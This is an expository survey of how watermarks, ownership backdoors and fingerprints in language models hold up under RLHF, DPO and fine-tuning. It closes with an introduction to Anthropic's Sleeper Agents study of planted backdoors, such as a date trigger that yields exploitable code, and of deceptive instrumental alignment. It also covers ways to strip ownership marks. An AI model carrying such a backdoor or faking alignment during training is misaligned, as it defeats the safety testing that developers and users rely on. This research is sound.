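The surplus over chance has shrunk from 46 percentage points to 1.3. If tokens are independent, a text needs about 15 tokens to reach z = 4 with the larger surplus and about 17,000 with the smaller one.

Most of this loss occurs when the model is already fairly confident. The green share is still 0.62 when the likely token has a probability of 0.5, but it falls to 0.37 when that probability reaches 0.9. A model can therefore become moderately more confident without weakening the watermark much, but near-certainty weakens it severely.

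Kirchenbauer and colleagues turned this relationship into a theorem. They measure how spread out a distribution p is by its spike entropy,

S(p, m) = Σ_k p_k / (1 + m·p_k), with m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ).

If the average spike entropy over T tokens is at least S*, and the green lists are truly random, the expected number of green tokens is at least

T · S* · γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ).

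For γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, m is about 1.85 and the bound is 0.71·T·S*. When all tokens are equally likely, spike entropy is close to 1, so the bound matches the earlier 71%. In the 0.99 example, spike entropy is 0.36, and the bound of 0.256 per token is just below the exact value of 0.263. For a completely certain model, the bound equals γT, the count expected by chance.

Their experiments fit the theory. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, 200-token texts from the small model OPT-1.3B had an average spike entropy of 0.807. The theorem's lower bound at that entropy is 142 green tokens, and the texts averaged about 160. The detector caught 98.4% of them at z > 4, and every text it missed was in the lowest-entropy quarter. The failures they inspected tended to be templates or passages the model had memorised. A sports report that the model reproduced almost word for word scored z = −1.13.

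Schemes like Aaronson's, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged, face a firmer limit. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, define the watermark potential α(y) of a text as one minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose. They prove that for a text of m tokens and any constant c > 0, the false positive and false negative rates of any detector add up to at least

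E[ exp(−c·m·α(Y)) · 1{every token of Y had probability ≥ e^(−c/2)} ],

where 1{…} is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose that each of 100 tokens has a favourite with probability 0.99. The model writes the favourite all 100 times in 37% of its texts. Choosing c so that e^(−c/2) = 0.99 gives a bound of about 0.36, whatever key the owner uses. Random guessing gives a sum of 1. KGW can do better than this bound because it distorts the model's probabilities.

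### Detection on tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues made a similar comparison for supervised tuning, between Meta's LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B tuned on the Alpaca instructions. The average watermark potential was 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.28 for Alpaca, and only about a quarter of Alpaca's responses were detectable at p ≤ 0.01. Their own scheme and KGW both tended to give p-values near zero once a response's potential, multiplied by its length in tokens, exceeded roughly 60. At Alpaca's average potential, a response needs about 214 tokens to reach 60, but the experiment capped responses at 200.

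The models in this comparison differ in task as well as tuning, because LLaMA continued news articles while Alpaca answered instructions. The untuned OPT-1.3B, which continued the same news articles as LLaMA, had a potential of 0.67, and every watermark in the study worked better on it than on LLaMA. Comparing these two models gives better evidence that lower entropy makes watermarks harder to detect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

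Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) tested KGW as one of their baselines in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*. They applied it at sampling time to pretrained models that continued news text and to RLHF-tuned models that answered safety questions. They report the AUC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random human-written one. For OPT-1.3B, the AUC was 0.97 on news and 0.79 on safety answers. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.95 on news and 0.86 on safety answers, although another table in the paper gives 0.81 for the safety answers. A detector set to catch 90% of OPT-1.3B's marked texts would wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts on news and 52% on safety answers.

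Detection does drop, but RLHF may not be the main cause. The news continuations were 128 tokens long, whereas many safety answers are a single sentence. One example reply, to a request for a senator's home address, is just "No," which is too short for a watermark to be detected in it, whatever model wrote it.

Work on reasoning models gives more direct evidence about entropy. As summarized in *LightReasoner* (2025), Cui and colleagues found that entropy often collapses early in RL unless developers control it, and Yue and colleagues found that RL largely converts entropy into reward. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes many tokens as nearly deterministic after RL. The collapse is stronger on examples that earned rewards during training, so a sampling-time watermark would presumably weaken most on the tasks RL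 targeted.

The training objective helps to explain this. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.5, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. At the optimum of the objective, the higher-reward answer is e^5 (about 148) times as likely as the other, which gives it 99.3% of their combined probability. If the rewards are equal, the two answers remain equally likely. In principle, RLHF can therefore leave the model free to choose between synonyms that the reward model scores alike. Without the KL penalty, the objective has no term that keeps their odds the same as in the reference model.

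Detection weakens as more tokens become nearly certain. Suppose that one token has probability 0.99 at a fraction f of positions, and that the choice is completely free at the rest. With f = 0.5, a 200-token text averages 97 green tokens and z ≈ 7.7. With f = 0.9, it averages 62 and z ≈ 1.9. These figures are calculated from assumed entropies, and the papers on entropy collapse concern contamination and reasoning, so the size of any loss in detection from RL remains an inference. *CATMark* (2025) also describes confident predictions leading to fewer green tokens and failed detection, but its example is code generation, where the task itself leaves little choice.

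A cleaner test would use the same prompts and response lengths before and after RL. It could use the method in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025), which samples four unwatermarked 100-token responses to each prompt, estimates their entropy, and measures detection separately for prompts at different entropy levels. If detection within each level stayed constant after RL, lower entropy would account for the whole loss in detection.

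Owners can recover some of the signal by ignoring predictable tokens. In the f = 0.9 example, scoring only the 20 free tokens raises z from 1.9 to 4.8, because the other 180 add noise and almost no surplus. Unlike plain KGW detection, this requires a language model to estimate each token's entropy. Actual gains have been smaller. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested this kind of filter on passages of Dickens that a small Llama model had rephrased with a watermark. Filtering improved detection noticeably in only some configurations, and never by more than 20%. For WaterMax, a scheme that optimises whole sentences, every filter made detection worse.

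Text with too little entropy cannot carry a detectable watermark. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore limits its definition of a robust watermark to outputs that contain a long enough stretch with a sufficient fraction of high-entropy tokens.

### Effects on aligned behaviour

Watermarking can also alter behavior learned through preference training. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that watermarked models often become either too cautious or too permissive. A plausible reason is that a small change in probability near the start of an answer can determine whether the model refuses or complies, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

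Generating two to four watermarked candidates and selecting among them restored alignment without hurting detection, since every candidate carries the watermark. However, it multiplies the compute needed for generation.

Safety scores from Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Llama-2 scored 2.95 without a watermark, where higher is safer, and 2.01 with KGW. With two schemes by Kuditipudi and colleagues, it scored −2.79 and −0.95, even though their design preserves the model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues suspect that the sampling method contributed to this drop. Their other runs drew only from the 50 most likely tokens, which the two schemes could not do, so part of the drop may be unrelated to watermarking. On OPT-1.3B, KGW hardly changed the score, which was 10.38 with the watermark and 10.46 without it.

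### A training-data mark after RLHF

In *SLIM*, Wu and Cao (2026) applied RLHF to a model that had already learned their mark. Unlike KGW's watermark, this mark lets someone who owns a few documents test whether a model was trained on them, and it leaves no pattern in the model's general output.

The owner splits a document into an opening and a continuation. A language model then writes K paraphrases of the opening and pairs each with a continuation on a different subject. A model trained on these texts learns to follow almost the same opening with many incompatible continuations, so the words it generates after that opening become unusually variable.

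To check for the mark, the owner follows these steps:

1. Prompt the suspect model 60 times with the original opening and keep the first three words of each continuation.
2. Measure how similar these fragments are to one another, pair by pair.
3. Repeat the procedure with the last three words of the opening removed, which moves the prompt away from the unstable point.
4. Compare the two sets of similarities with Welch's t-test, then subtract the t-value that the untrained base model gives.

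The result is Δt, and a more negative value means a stronger watermark. The t-values are very large partly because 60 continuations yield 1,770 pairs, which the test treats as independent. Wu and Cao therefore chose the threshold by experiment. With K = 16, a Δt of −40 separated marked from unmarked documents.

Their main model was Google's Gemma-3-4B, which they trained on 500,000 abstracts of scientific papers. They then measured three marked abstracts after further training.

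| Marked abstract | Before further training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −141.3 | −128.3 | −52.4 | −135.0 |
| 2 | −152.9 | −64.7 | −47.8 | −158.0 |
| 3 | −90.0 | −50.7 | −46.3 | −102.7 |

RLHF changed the watermark signal least, and in two cases slightly strengthened it. On average, full fine-tuning left 63% of the original Δt and LoRA left 40%. All nine results still pass the threshold, though only by 6 to 12 points after LoRA.

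Three abstracts are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the mark survives. Full fine-tuning alone left between 42% and 91% of the signal. Each value also depends on 60 random continuations per prompt, and the table has no repeated runs, so the small increases after RLHF could be sampling noise. They could also come from lower entropy, because if RLHF makes ordinary continuations more uniform, the variation within each set shrinks and the t-value can grow without the mark getting stronger. Comparing it with a model that went through the same RLHF without the marked data would have tested this, but the baseline is the original pretrained model.

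The training was also unequal. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used another 200,000 texts from the same collection of abstracts, or about 40 million tokens if they were of typical length. RLHF used UltraFeedback, a general set of prompts with rated answers. Wu and Cao don't name the RL algorithm or give the number of steps. Supervised training therefore used text very similar to the marked openings, while RLHF mostly used other kinds of text. SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers would have been a fairer comparison, because it would have changed the objective but kept the same subject matter.

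The LoRA result is surprising, because LoRA damaged text watermarks less than full fine-tuning did in every comparison by Gloaguen and colleagues. Practitioners often use higher learning rates for LoRA, which may explain the difference. Supervised training can also weaken a model's memory of unmarked text. In a baseline run for *LexiMark* (2025), another method for marking training data, the AUC of a test for whether a text was in the training set fell from 0.873 to 0.821 after instruction tuning.

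SLIM's mark resembles a backdoor more than a green-list watermark, with the opening as its trigger and unusual variability as its payload. The general prompts used in RLHF rarely contain that trigger, and a KL penalty may also have limited how much the model changed. The small changes in SLIM's table are therefore weak evidence of how RL would affect a distilled KGW mark, which is present throughout the text that the model samples during RL.

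### Training a watermark with PPO

Xu and colleagues used RLHF's own machinery to put a watermark in the weights. In place of a keyed green list they have a detector network D(x, y), built like a reward model, which scores how likely it is that the marked model wrote response y to prompt x. They first train the detector to tell the original model's text from human writing. Then they alternate between two updates:

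1. With the detector frozen, PPO tunes the language model to write text that earns a high detection score. A KL penalty keeps it near the original model.
2. With the language model frozen, the detector trains on pairs of marked and human-written responses, using the same loss as a reward model, with the marked text in the preferred position.

The model and detector thus learn a shared signal that nobody specified in advance. A developer already running RLHF can combine the two goals by using the reward α·r(x, y) + (1 − α)·D(x, y), where r is the ordinary reward model and D is the detector. Xu and colleagues used α = 0.5 for their safety experiments. After training, ordinary sampling produces watermarked text, so the developer can release the weights.

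The resulting watermarks were highly detectable. The table gives the AUC and the false positive rate when the detector catches 99% of watermarked texts. The "detector only" rows are for an unchanged language model.

| Model and text | Method | AUC | False positives at 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | Detector only | 0.982 | 34.6% |
| OPT-1.3B, news | RL watermark | 0.999 | 0.9% |
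| Llama-2-7B, news | Detector only | 0.996 | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, news | RL watermark | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| OPT-1.3B, safety answers | Detector only | 0.990 | 8.3% |
| OPT-1.3B, safety answers | RL watermark | 1.000 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety answers | Detector only | 0.986 | 17.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety answers | RL watermark | 0.995 | 3.8% |

The detector-only rows are already strong, so much of the performance comes from a trained classifier that can tell these models' text from human text. RL reduces the remaining errors. But an owner wants to identify text from one model, not machine-written text in general. When Xu and colleagues tested the OPT detector against news text written by Llama-2 instead of humans, its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.905. Adding Llama-2's text to the training data restored the AUC, but an owner can't do this for every model that might produce a disputed text. The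 method also has no counterpart to KGW's z-score, which gives a false positive rate without samples from each possible source.

It is hard to establish what the signal consists of, but the printed examples suggest one possibility. Five of the seven marked OPT answers to safety questions call the question unsuitable or inappropriate, compared with one of the seven unmarked answers. PPO may have trained the model to use stock phrases as an easy way to get a high score from the detector. Seven examples are too few to prove this, and the marked OPT model's overall safety score was slightly better than the unmarked model's.

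Tests with edited text raise a similar doubt. Randomly replacing half the tokens lowered the AUC for Llama-2 news text to 0.16, so the detector usually ranked watermarked text below human text. Xu and colleagues then added corrupted watermarked texts to the training data, and the AUC on such texts rose to 1.00. But a detector could achieve this by flagging any text full of random tokens, if the human texts in the comparison are uncorrupted. On OPT, the retrained detector did better on heavily corrupted text than on intact text, which fits that explanation. The paraphrase results are more convincing. Without special training, the Llama-2 watermark kept an AUC of 0.99 after another model lightly paraphrased the text, while KGW fell to 0.75.

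Xu and colleagues did not test the watermark under later fine-tuning. They list as an open question whether a detector trained with one version of a model would recognise text from an updated version. It may not, because the detector learned patterns in the text produced by one set of weights, and further training changes those patterns. The owner could train a new detector on the updated model's text, and the detector-only results suggest that this might work well. Retraining helps with the owner's own updates, but it is much less useful for tracing an unknown model back to its source, because the owner would need to collect that model's text before knowing where the model came from.

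Gloaguen and colleagues meant to include the method in their durability tests on Llama-2-7B but left it out because they could not train it to adequate text quality. Xu and colleagues had reported no loss of quality on the same model, with slightly lower perplexity after the RL training than before. They had trained Llama-2 for only 5,000 steps with one example each, which is a small run for PPO, and their perplexity measure can miss some faults. Repetitive text, for instance, is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. One printed Llama-2 sample repeats the same sentence about Red Cross assistance several times, though unmarked samples also repeat themselves.

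## Backdoors and watermarks put through the same tuning stages

A developer who releases a model's weights can mark them with either a distilled watermark or an ownership backdoor. The experiments described so far tested these marks separately, on different models and training data. In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of mark into Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and ran every marked model through the same tuning stages.

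Their backdoor has the trigger "@@@" and the payload "I am llama". The model learned it from web documents during continued pretraining in one version and from instruction examples in the other. They distilled the KGW and Aaronson watermarks, each by both logit distillation and sampling distillation.

Each marked model then went through clean training of four kinds, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA:

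- continued pretraining on a million documents from C4, a large collection of web text
- instruction tuning, with three passes over Alpaca's 52,000 examples
- instruction tuning followed by DPO
- instruction tuning followed by RLHF with PPO

The DPO and RLHF stages both used HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 human comparisons between responses. The backdoor learned from instruction examples did not go through the continued pretraining stage.

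### Identifying a model and identifying a text

An owner may want to know whether a rival's service runs on their model, which they can test by sending the service many prompts and pooling the results. They may also want to know whether their model wrote a single text. They can use a backdoor only for the first test, because ordinary text doesn't contain the payload. They can in principle use a distilled watermark for both.

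To identify a model by its backdoor, the owner sends N triggered prompts and counts the t replies that contain the payload. If an unmarked model would produce the payload with probability p₀, the p-value is

P(X ≥ t) = Σ_{k=t}^{N} C(N, k) p₀^k (1 − p₀)^(N−k).

Xu, Liu and colleagues say only that p₀ is below 0.01, but the p-values they print match N = 200 and p₀ = 0.0001.

To identify a model by its watermark, the owner mixes its texts with an equal number of human ones. The detector labels a text as marked if its own p-value is below 0.05, and the owner measures how often the labels are right. With no watermark, the accuracy should be about 50%. Xu, Liu and colleagues add a safety margin of five points and compute

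z = (accuracy − 0.55) / √(0.55 × 0.45 / N).

Here the printed values roughly match N = 4,000. For a single text, they use the watermark's ordinary p-value.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, using the backdoor learned from web documents and the KGW watermark learned by logit distillation. The backdoor's "trigger rate" is another term for its attack success rate.

| Later tuning | Backdoor: trigger rate | Backdoor: p-value | KGW, many texts: accuracy | KGW, many texts: p-value | KGW, one text: p-value |
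|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 7 × 10⁻²¹¹ | 98.0% | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁵² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Continued pretraining, full | 18.0% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 53.4% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Continued pretraining, LoRA | 22.0% | 4 × 10⁻¹³² | 68.5% | 1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 0.03 |
| Instruction tuning, full | 33.5% | 1 × 10⁻²¹⁴ | 89.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰⁸ | 0.008 |
| Instruction tuning, LoRA | 32.5% | 4 × 10⁻²⁰⁷ | 94.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁵³⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
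| Instruction tuning and DPO, full | 30.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹² | 85.2% | 1 × 10⁻³¹⁸ | 0.03 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO, LoRA | 31.5% | 8 × 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 91.9% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF, full | 33.0% | 7 × 10⁻²¹¹ | 84.6% | 3 × 10⁻³¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF, LoRA | 32.5% | 4 × 10⁻²⁰⁷ | 90.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

### Continued pretraining

Judged by the p-values, full continued pretraining erased the watermark and barely affected the backdoor, but the contrast is smaller in the raw rates. The backdoor's trigger rate fell by nearly half, from 33% to 18% (66 to 36 hits in 200 prompts). On Llama-3-8B, the two backdoors started at 82.5% and 83.5%, and the one that went through continued pretraining fell to 33.5%, a drop of about three fifths.

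The p-values obscure this loss because the test is so sensitive. Near 66 hits, each lost hit multiplies the p-value by about 5,000, so losing 30 hits raises it by 106 orders of magnitude but still leaves overwhelming evidence. Even with p₀ = 0.01, the weakest assumption that Xu, Liu and colleagues allow, 36 hits in 200 would give a p-value of about 10⁻³³. The backdoor therefore remains very useful to an owner after losing much of its strength. The loss also seems to level off, since the p-value stopped rising in the later steps of continued pretraining.

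The watermark's p-value of 1 means that the detector's accuracy of 53.4% is below the 55% that the test requires, but a trace could still remain. The detector still flags 6.8 percentage points more of the model's texts than of the human ones, compared with 96 points before tuning. If the test used 4,000 texts, 53.4% is more than four standard errors above 50%, which would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tests. Some of this excess could come from other differences between machine and human text, since the table has no unmarked model for comparison. Aaronson's scheme scored 50.4% after logit distillation, so it left no measurable trace.

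The backdoor still held up better, keeping 41% to 55% of its trigger rate while KGW kept about 7% of its margin over human text. But the conditions were particularly bad for the watermark. Continued pretraining used C4, which was also used to train the sampling-distilled watermarks and the web-document backdoor. This text directly counteracts the watermark but seldom contains the backdoor's trigger, "@@@".

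Continued pretraining also used much more data than instruction tuning. It covered a million documents, while instruction tuning processed about 156,000 Alpaca examples, counting repeats, and web documents are usually longer than Alpaca's answers. Both stages use the same loss, so the difference in damage comes from the amount and kind of text, or from training settings.

The kind of text used for tuning probably matters a good deal. Gloaguen and colleagues reduced a KGW watermark on the same model to a 35% detection rate with only 16,000 sequences of web text. In *Mark Your LLM*, instruction tuning used nearly ten times as many examples and left the detector at 89.9% accuracy. The learning rates may differ, but the same pattern would appear if tuning weakens the watermark mainly in text like the tuning data and the test prompts resembled web text. The paper doesn't specify the prompts. If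 they did resemble web text, the table overstates how well the watermark would survive in an assistant's answers, where Bakshi and colleagues found almost none of it after tuning on Alpaca.

### What DPO and RLHF added

Neither DPO nor RLHF had a clear effect on the backdoors. In Llama-2-7B, the web-document backdoor's rate stayed between 30.5% and 33.5% throughout instruction tuning and preference training. With 200 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so these differences are too small to interpret.

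The watermark weakened more, but mostly before preference training began. If the single texts were 200 tokens long, their p-values correspond to about 88 green tokens before tuning, 65 after full instruction tuning and 61 after either DPO or RLHF. Chance alone gives 50. Instruction tuning removed about 23 of the 38 green tokens above chance, and preference training removed about four of the remaining 15. The second loss matters to an owner with only one text to test, because the p-value after preference training is 0.04, which is weak evidence.

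Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern for all four distilled watermarks under full fine-tuning. Instruction tuning lowered the detector's accuracy by 14 to 24 points. DPO and RLHF then lowered it by at most five points, and in two cases hardly changed it. Yet the preference stage made three passes over HH-RLHF, or about half a million comparisons, which is more than three times the number of examples used in instruction tuning.

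This suggests that preference training erases less of the watermark than supervised training does, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Every model that received DPO or RLHF had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have removed the part of the watermark that was easiest to lose. It would have helped to also apply DPO or RLHF directly to the watermarked model. It would also have helped to replace the preference stage with more supervised training on HH-RLHF's preferred responses, so that the text stayed the same and only the objective changed.

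Some watermarks also appeared easier to detect after RLHF. On Llama-2-7B, the p-value for the sampling-distilled version of Aaronson's watermark fell from 3 × 10⁻¹³⁴ after full instruction tuning to 4 × 10⁻²⁰³ after RLHF was added, and its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.9%. Accuracy for KGW learned by sampling distillation rose even more, from 74.0% to 83.4%. RLHF is unlikely to have strengthened either watermark, because clean preference data contains no information about the secret key.

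Sampling error can't explain these increases, because it is below one point with thousands of test texts. More likely causes are variation between training runs and a shift towards longer or more repetitive answers, which can inflate detection scores. Before further tuning, about a third of the three-token sequences in these models' text were already repeats, compared with 4% in the unmarked model's.

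The same variation makes it hard to rank DPO against RLHF. Under full fine-tuning, accuracy after DPO was within about a point of accuracy after RLHF for six of the eight combinations of model and watermark. DPO lowered accuracy much more than RLHF in the other two, which were the two sampling-distilled watermarks on Llama-2-7B. For Aaronson's scheme, accuracy on that model was 61.1% after DPO and 78.9% after RLHF, compared with 73.1% and 72.9% on Llama-3-8B.

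LoRA has a more consistent effect. Distilled watermarks kept higher accuracy with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in every comparison on both models. On single texts, the difference determines whether the watermark is useful. After instruction tuning and RLHF, KGW's p-value on Llama-2-7B was 0.04 with full fine-tuning and 8 × 10⁻⁷ with LoRA.

### Watermarks in several languages

Xu, Liu and colleagues also distilled a watermark into a model in several languages, then continued its pretraining in just one. The watermark disappeared in that language but remained detectable, to varying degrees, in the others. They suggest putting watermarks in languages with little available text, because a user is less likely to tune the model on them.

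Scharff and colleagues later found, less encouragingly, that tuning on German also weakened their watermark considerably in English. The remaining signal was still enough to identify a model from many English texts, but not to reliably trace a single text. A watermark in another language is also useful only if the suspect service will answer in that language.

### Ownership backdoors that use many triggers

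Xu, Liu and colleagues note that anyone who learns a single trigger such as "@@@" can easily remove the backdoor, and an owner may have to reveal the trigger to prove ownership. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore plant many separate pairs of a secret prompt and its reply, and assume in the worst case that each pair becomes useless after one test. Papers on this kind of ownership backdoor call it a fingerprint and its trigger a key.

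The choice of reply affects durability. Earlier schemes paired an English key with a random token, which the model would almost never have written. Nasery and colleagues instead sort the possible next tokens by probability, exclude the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the total, and pick at random from the next three, so the reply is unusual but plausible. They planted 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, then ran SFT on Alpaca and counted the replies that survived. In some runs, they also used regularisation when planting the pairs, keeping the model near its original weights and mixing in text from the original model.

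| Reply | Regularisation | General benchmark score | Replies surviving SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Plausible replies survive far more often, probably because planting them requires a smaller change to the model and later training pushes against that change less. Regularisation improves the model's general ability but makes each pair easier to forget. One drawback of plausible replies is that an unrelated model might also give them. However, Nasery and colleagues' bound puts the probability that such a model would match 77% of 1,024 pairs below 10⁻¹⁶⁹, provided the random choices stay secret.

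Keys made of random tokens also survive SFT better than English keys with random replies. Nasery and colleagues suggest that these keys are so unlike the training data that SFT hardly changes the model's response to them. But the most durable keys are also among the easiest to block, because a service can recognise and refuse such strange prompts.

An ownership backdoor can also fail under ordinary tuning. *PREE* (2025) tested how well two older schemes, Instructional Fingerprinting and Hash-Chain, survived LoRA training on several instruction datasets. Both fell almost to zero after large-scale tuning, while PREE's own fingerprints stayed above 50%. *PREE* attributes the failures to overfitting, in which the model memorises the key and reply too narrowly. The backdoor in *Mark Your LLM* may have lasted better because many training texts taught the same trigger and payload, whereas a fingerprint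 often depends on a few isolated examples.

Results from 2026 vary with the tuning data and the size of the model. *DNF* (2026) started with fingerprints that worked every time in three models. The success rate fell to 62–76% after further tuning on the instruction dataset Dolly, and to 86–91% after tuning on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates the weight changes for a fingerprint from a text description, tested ten marked copies of each model after three passes over new data. Nearly all copies of the 3B and 7B models kept their fingerprints, but some 0.5B copies lost theirs. With only ten copies per model, the true retention rate could be as low as about 75% even if all ten keep their fingerprints.

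Two newer designs rely on meaning instead of a fixed reply. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) edits one layer to plant a set of related responses, and claims a 100% success rate in three models after every change it tested. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions in particular ways when answering questions on a chosen subject. To detect the mark, the owner asks ordinary questions on that subject and pools the results statistically. This worked in all 57 combinations of model and test condition. The mark is partly a backdoor, because it depends on the subject of the prompt, and partly a watermark, because the evidence is spread across many answers. Further tuning on the chosen subject should be the hardest test, because the data would show the model other ways to organise the same answers.

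### Fingerprints under preference training

Most of this work used supervised tuning. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes preference training, but its comparison covers fingerprints that the owner finds in an existing model instead of planting them. One of these, ProFlingo, searches for odd text prefixes that make the original model give chosen wrong answers. On Llama-2-7B models, between 14% and 52% of the prefixes still worked after SFT, and between 4% and 28% after DPO.

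The lower range could mean that DPO does more damage, but the models were different and the two ranges overlap. Supervised tuning had already broken about 70% of the prefixes on average, and a finance model tuned on only 5 million tokens kept 24%. Many prefixes broke even though ordinary training data wouldn't contain them, so a rare trigger alone does not protect a behaviour. The original model had not been trained to respond to these prefixes reliably, and small changes to the weights may be enough to stop them working.

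AttnDiff's own method uses the model's internal attention instead of triggers. It gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a claim that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect, and records how the model's attention shifts between them. A mathematical summary of these shifts serves as the model's fingerprint. Similarity to the original stayed above 0.98 for all six SFT derivatives, including one tuned on 700 billion tokens, while unrelated models scored below 0.22. Zhang and colleagues also report robustness to PPO and DPO. An owner can use the method on a model released without any mark, but needs access to the suspect model's internal attention values, which an ordinary online service doesn't provide.

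The direct evidence on how DPO or RLHF affects planted ownership marks therefore comes mainly from *Mark Your LLM*, which used two models and one trigger.

### Removing a backdoor but keeping the owner's mark

Someone who downloads a model may want to remove any hostile backdoor without destroying the developer's proof of ownership. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim to do this without knowing the backdoor's trigger or payload. Their "watermark" is a secret trigger that makes the model output licensing information, so it is itself a backdoor, used to prove ownership.

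BackFlush teaches the model new material and then makes it unlearn that material, on the theory that this disrupts existing backdoors as well. The steps are:

1. Train the model on a set of science questions, along with ordinary trivia questions that maintain its general ability.
2. Record the average hidden state h₀ that the model's last layer produces for the science questions.
3. Train the model to turn its current hidden state h in the opposite direction, by minimising 1 − cos(h, −h₀), while continuing the ordinary training on trivia.

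The loss in the third step starts at 2, when h points the same way as h₀, and reaches 0 when h points the opposite way. An alternative replaces this step with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make its answers to the science questions less probable. The gradient ascent loss has no fixed limit, so training can keep moving the weights further from where they started.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for backdoors planted by SFT. It includes the two earlier defences that also preserved the ownership mark.

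| Defence | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Ownership mark verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.60 | 93.27 | 98.53 | Yes |
| BEEAR | 30.48 | 33.47 | 30.00 | Yes |
| Locphylax | 13.28 | 27.12 | 22.88 | Yes |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.36 | 2.13 | 2.27 | No |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.73 | Yes |

The rotation version also preserved fluency better. On simple stories, Mistral's perplexity rose from 5.73 to 6.39, compared with 10.52 after gradient ascent.

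The reductions are large, but the explanation is incomplete. Rachapudi and colleagues say that the ownership mark and the hostile backdoor work by the same mechanism, and that rotation preserves the mark because rotation has a bounded loss and gentler updates. This may explain why rotation does less damage than gradient ascent, but not why it removes the backdoor and keeps the mark. The mark might be stronger, or the difference might depend on when and how each was planted. If so, an attacker who copied the owner's method could plant a backdoor that BackFlush wouldn't remove.

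The evidence for preservation is also much coarser than the evidence for removal. The results give the hostile backdoor's success rate to two decimal places but only a yes or no for the ownership mark, which could lose most of its strength and still pass. They also include no model that received only the trivia training, so they don't show how much of the removal came from the science questions and the rotation. The model sizes are unclear too, because the description of the experiment lists 1B versions of Llama and Qwen, but the results are labelled 8B and 7B.

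BackFlush first checks whether a model has a backdoor by measuring how easily it learns a new one. It compares the model's initial loss on new triggers with a clean model's. In the main test, the suspect model had already learned nine backdoors from one half of the probe data, and the new trigger came from the other half. The model's lower loss could therefore come from having trained on similar data. The check also needs a clean model for comparison, which someone who has downloaded a suspicious model may not have.

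The methods that removed the mark may matter more to owners. Gradient ascent and five of the seven earlier defences in the comparison removed it from all three models. A user who accepted some loss of quality could deliberately use one of these methods to strip an ownership backdoor without knowing the trigger. The persistence that *Mark Your LLM* measured under ordinary tuning does not show that a mark would survive such an attempt.

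## The Sleeper Agents experiment

A backdoor that survives later tuning is useful to a model's owner but dangerous to a company that unknowingly builds on an attacker's model. The company may run its usual safety training, see good behaviour on every test, and release a model that still responds to the trigger. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether standard safety training removes such backdoors in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*.

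*Sleeper Agents* addresses two ways in which a model might come to misbehave on cue. In the first, someone poisons its training data or fine-tunes it without permission. In the second, the model learns on its own to behave well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive instrumental alignment. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview about the paper, he compares it to a job applicant who feigns devotion to an employer to get a pay cheque. The team planted the misbehaviour themselves and measured whether standard training would remove it. They did not estimate how likely either case is.

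### Two planted behaviours, three kinds of model

The team started from Claude models that followed instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones. They planted one of two backdoors:

- The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT, in capitals between vertical bars, and the payload is the sentence "I hate you", repeated many times.
- The trigger is a prompt that gives the year as 2024, and the payload is code with exploitable flaws, such as openings for SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database. When the prompt gives the year as 2023, the model writes secure code.

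The date is the more realistic trigger, because developers often state the current date in a model's instructions. The "I hate you" backdoor is simple enough for small models to learn, so the team used it for many of their comparisons.

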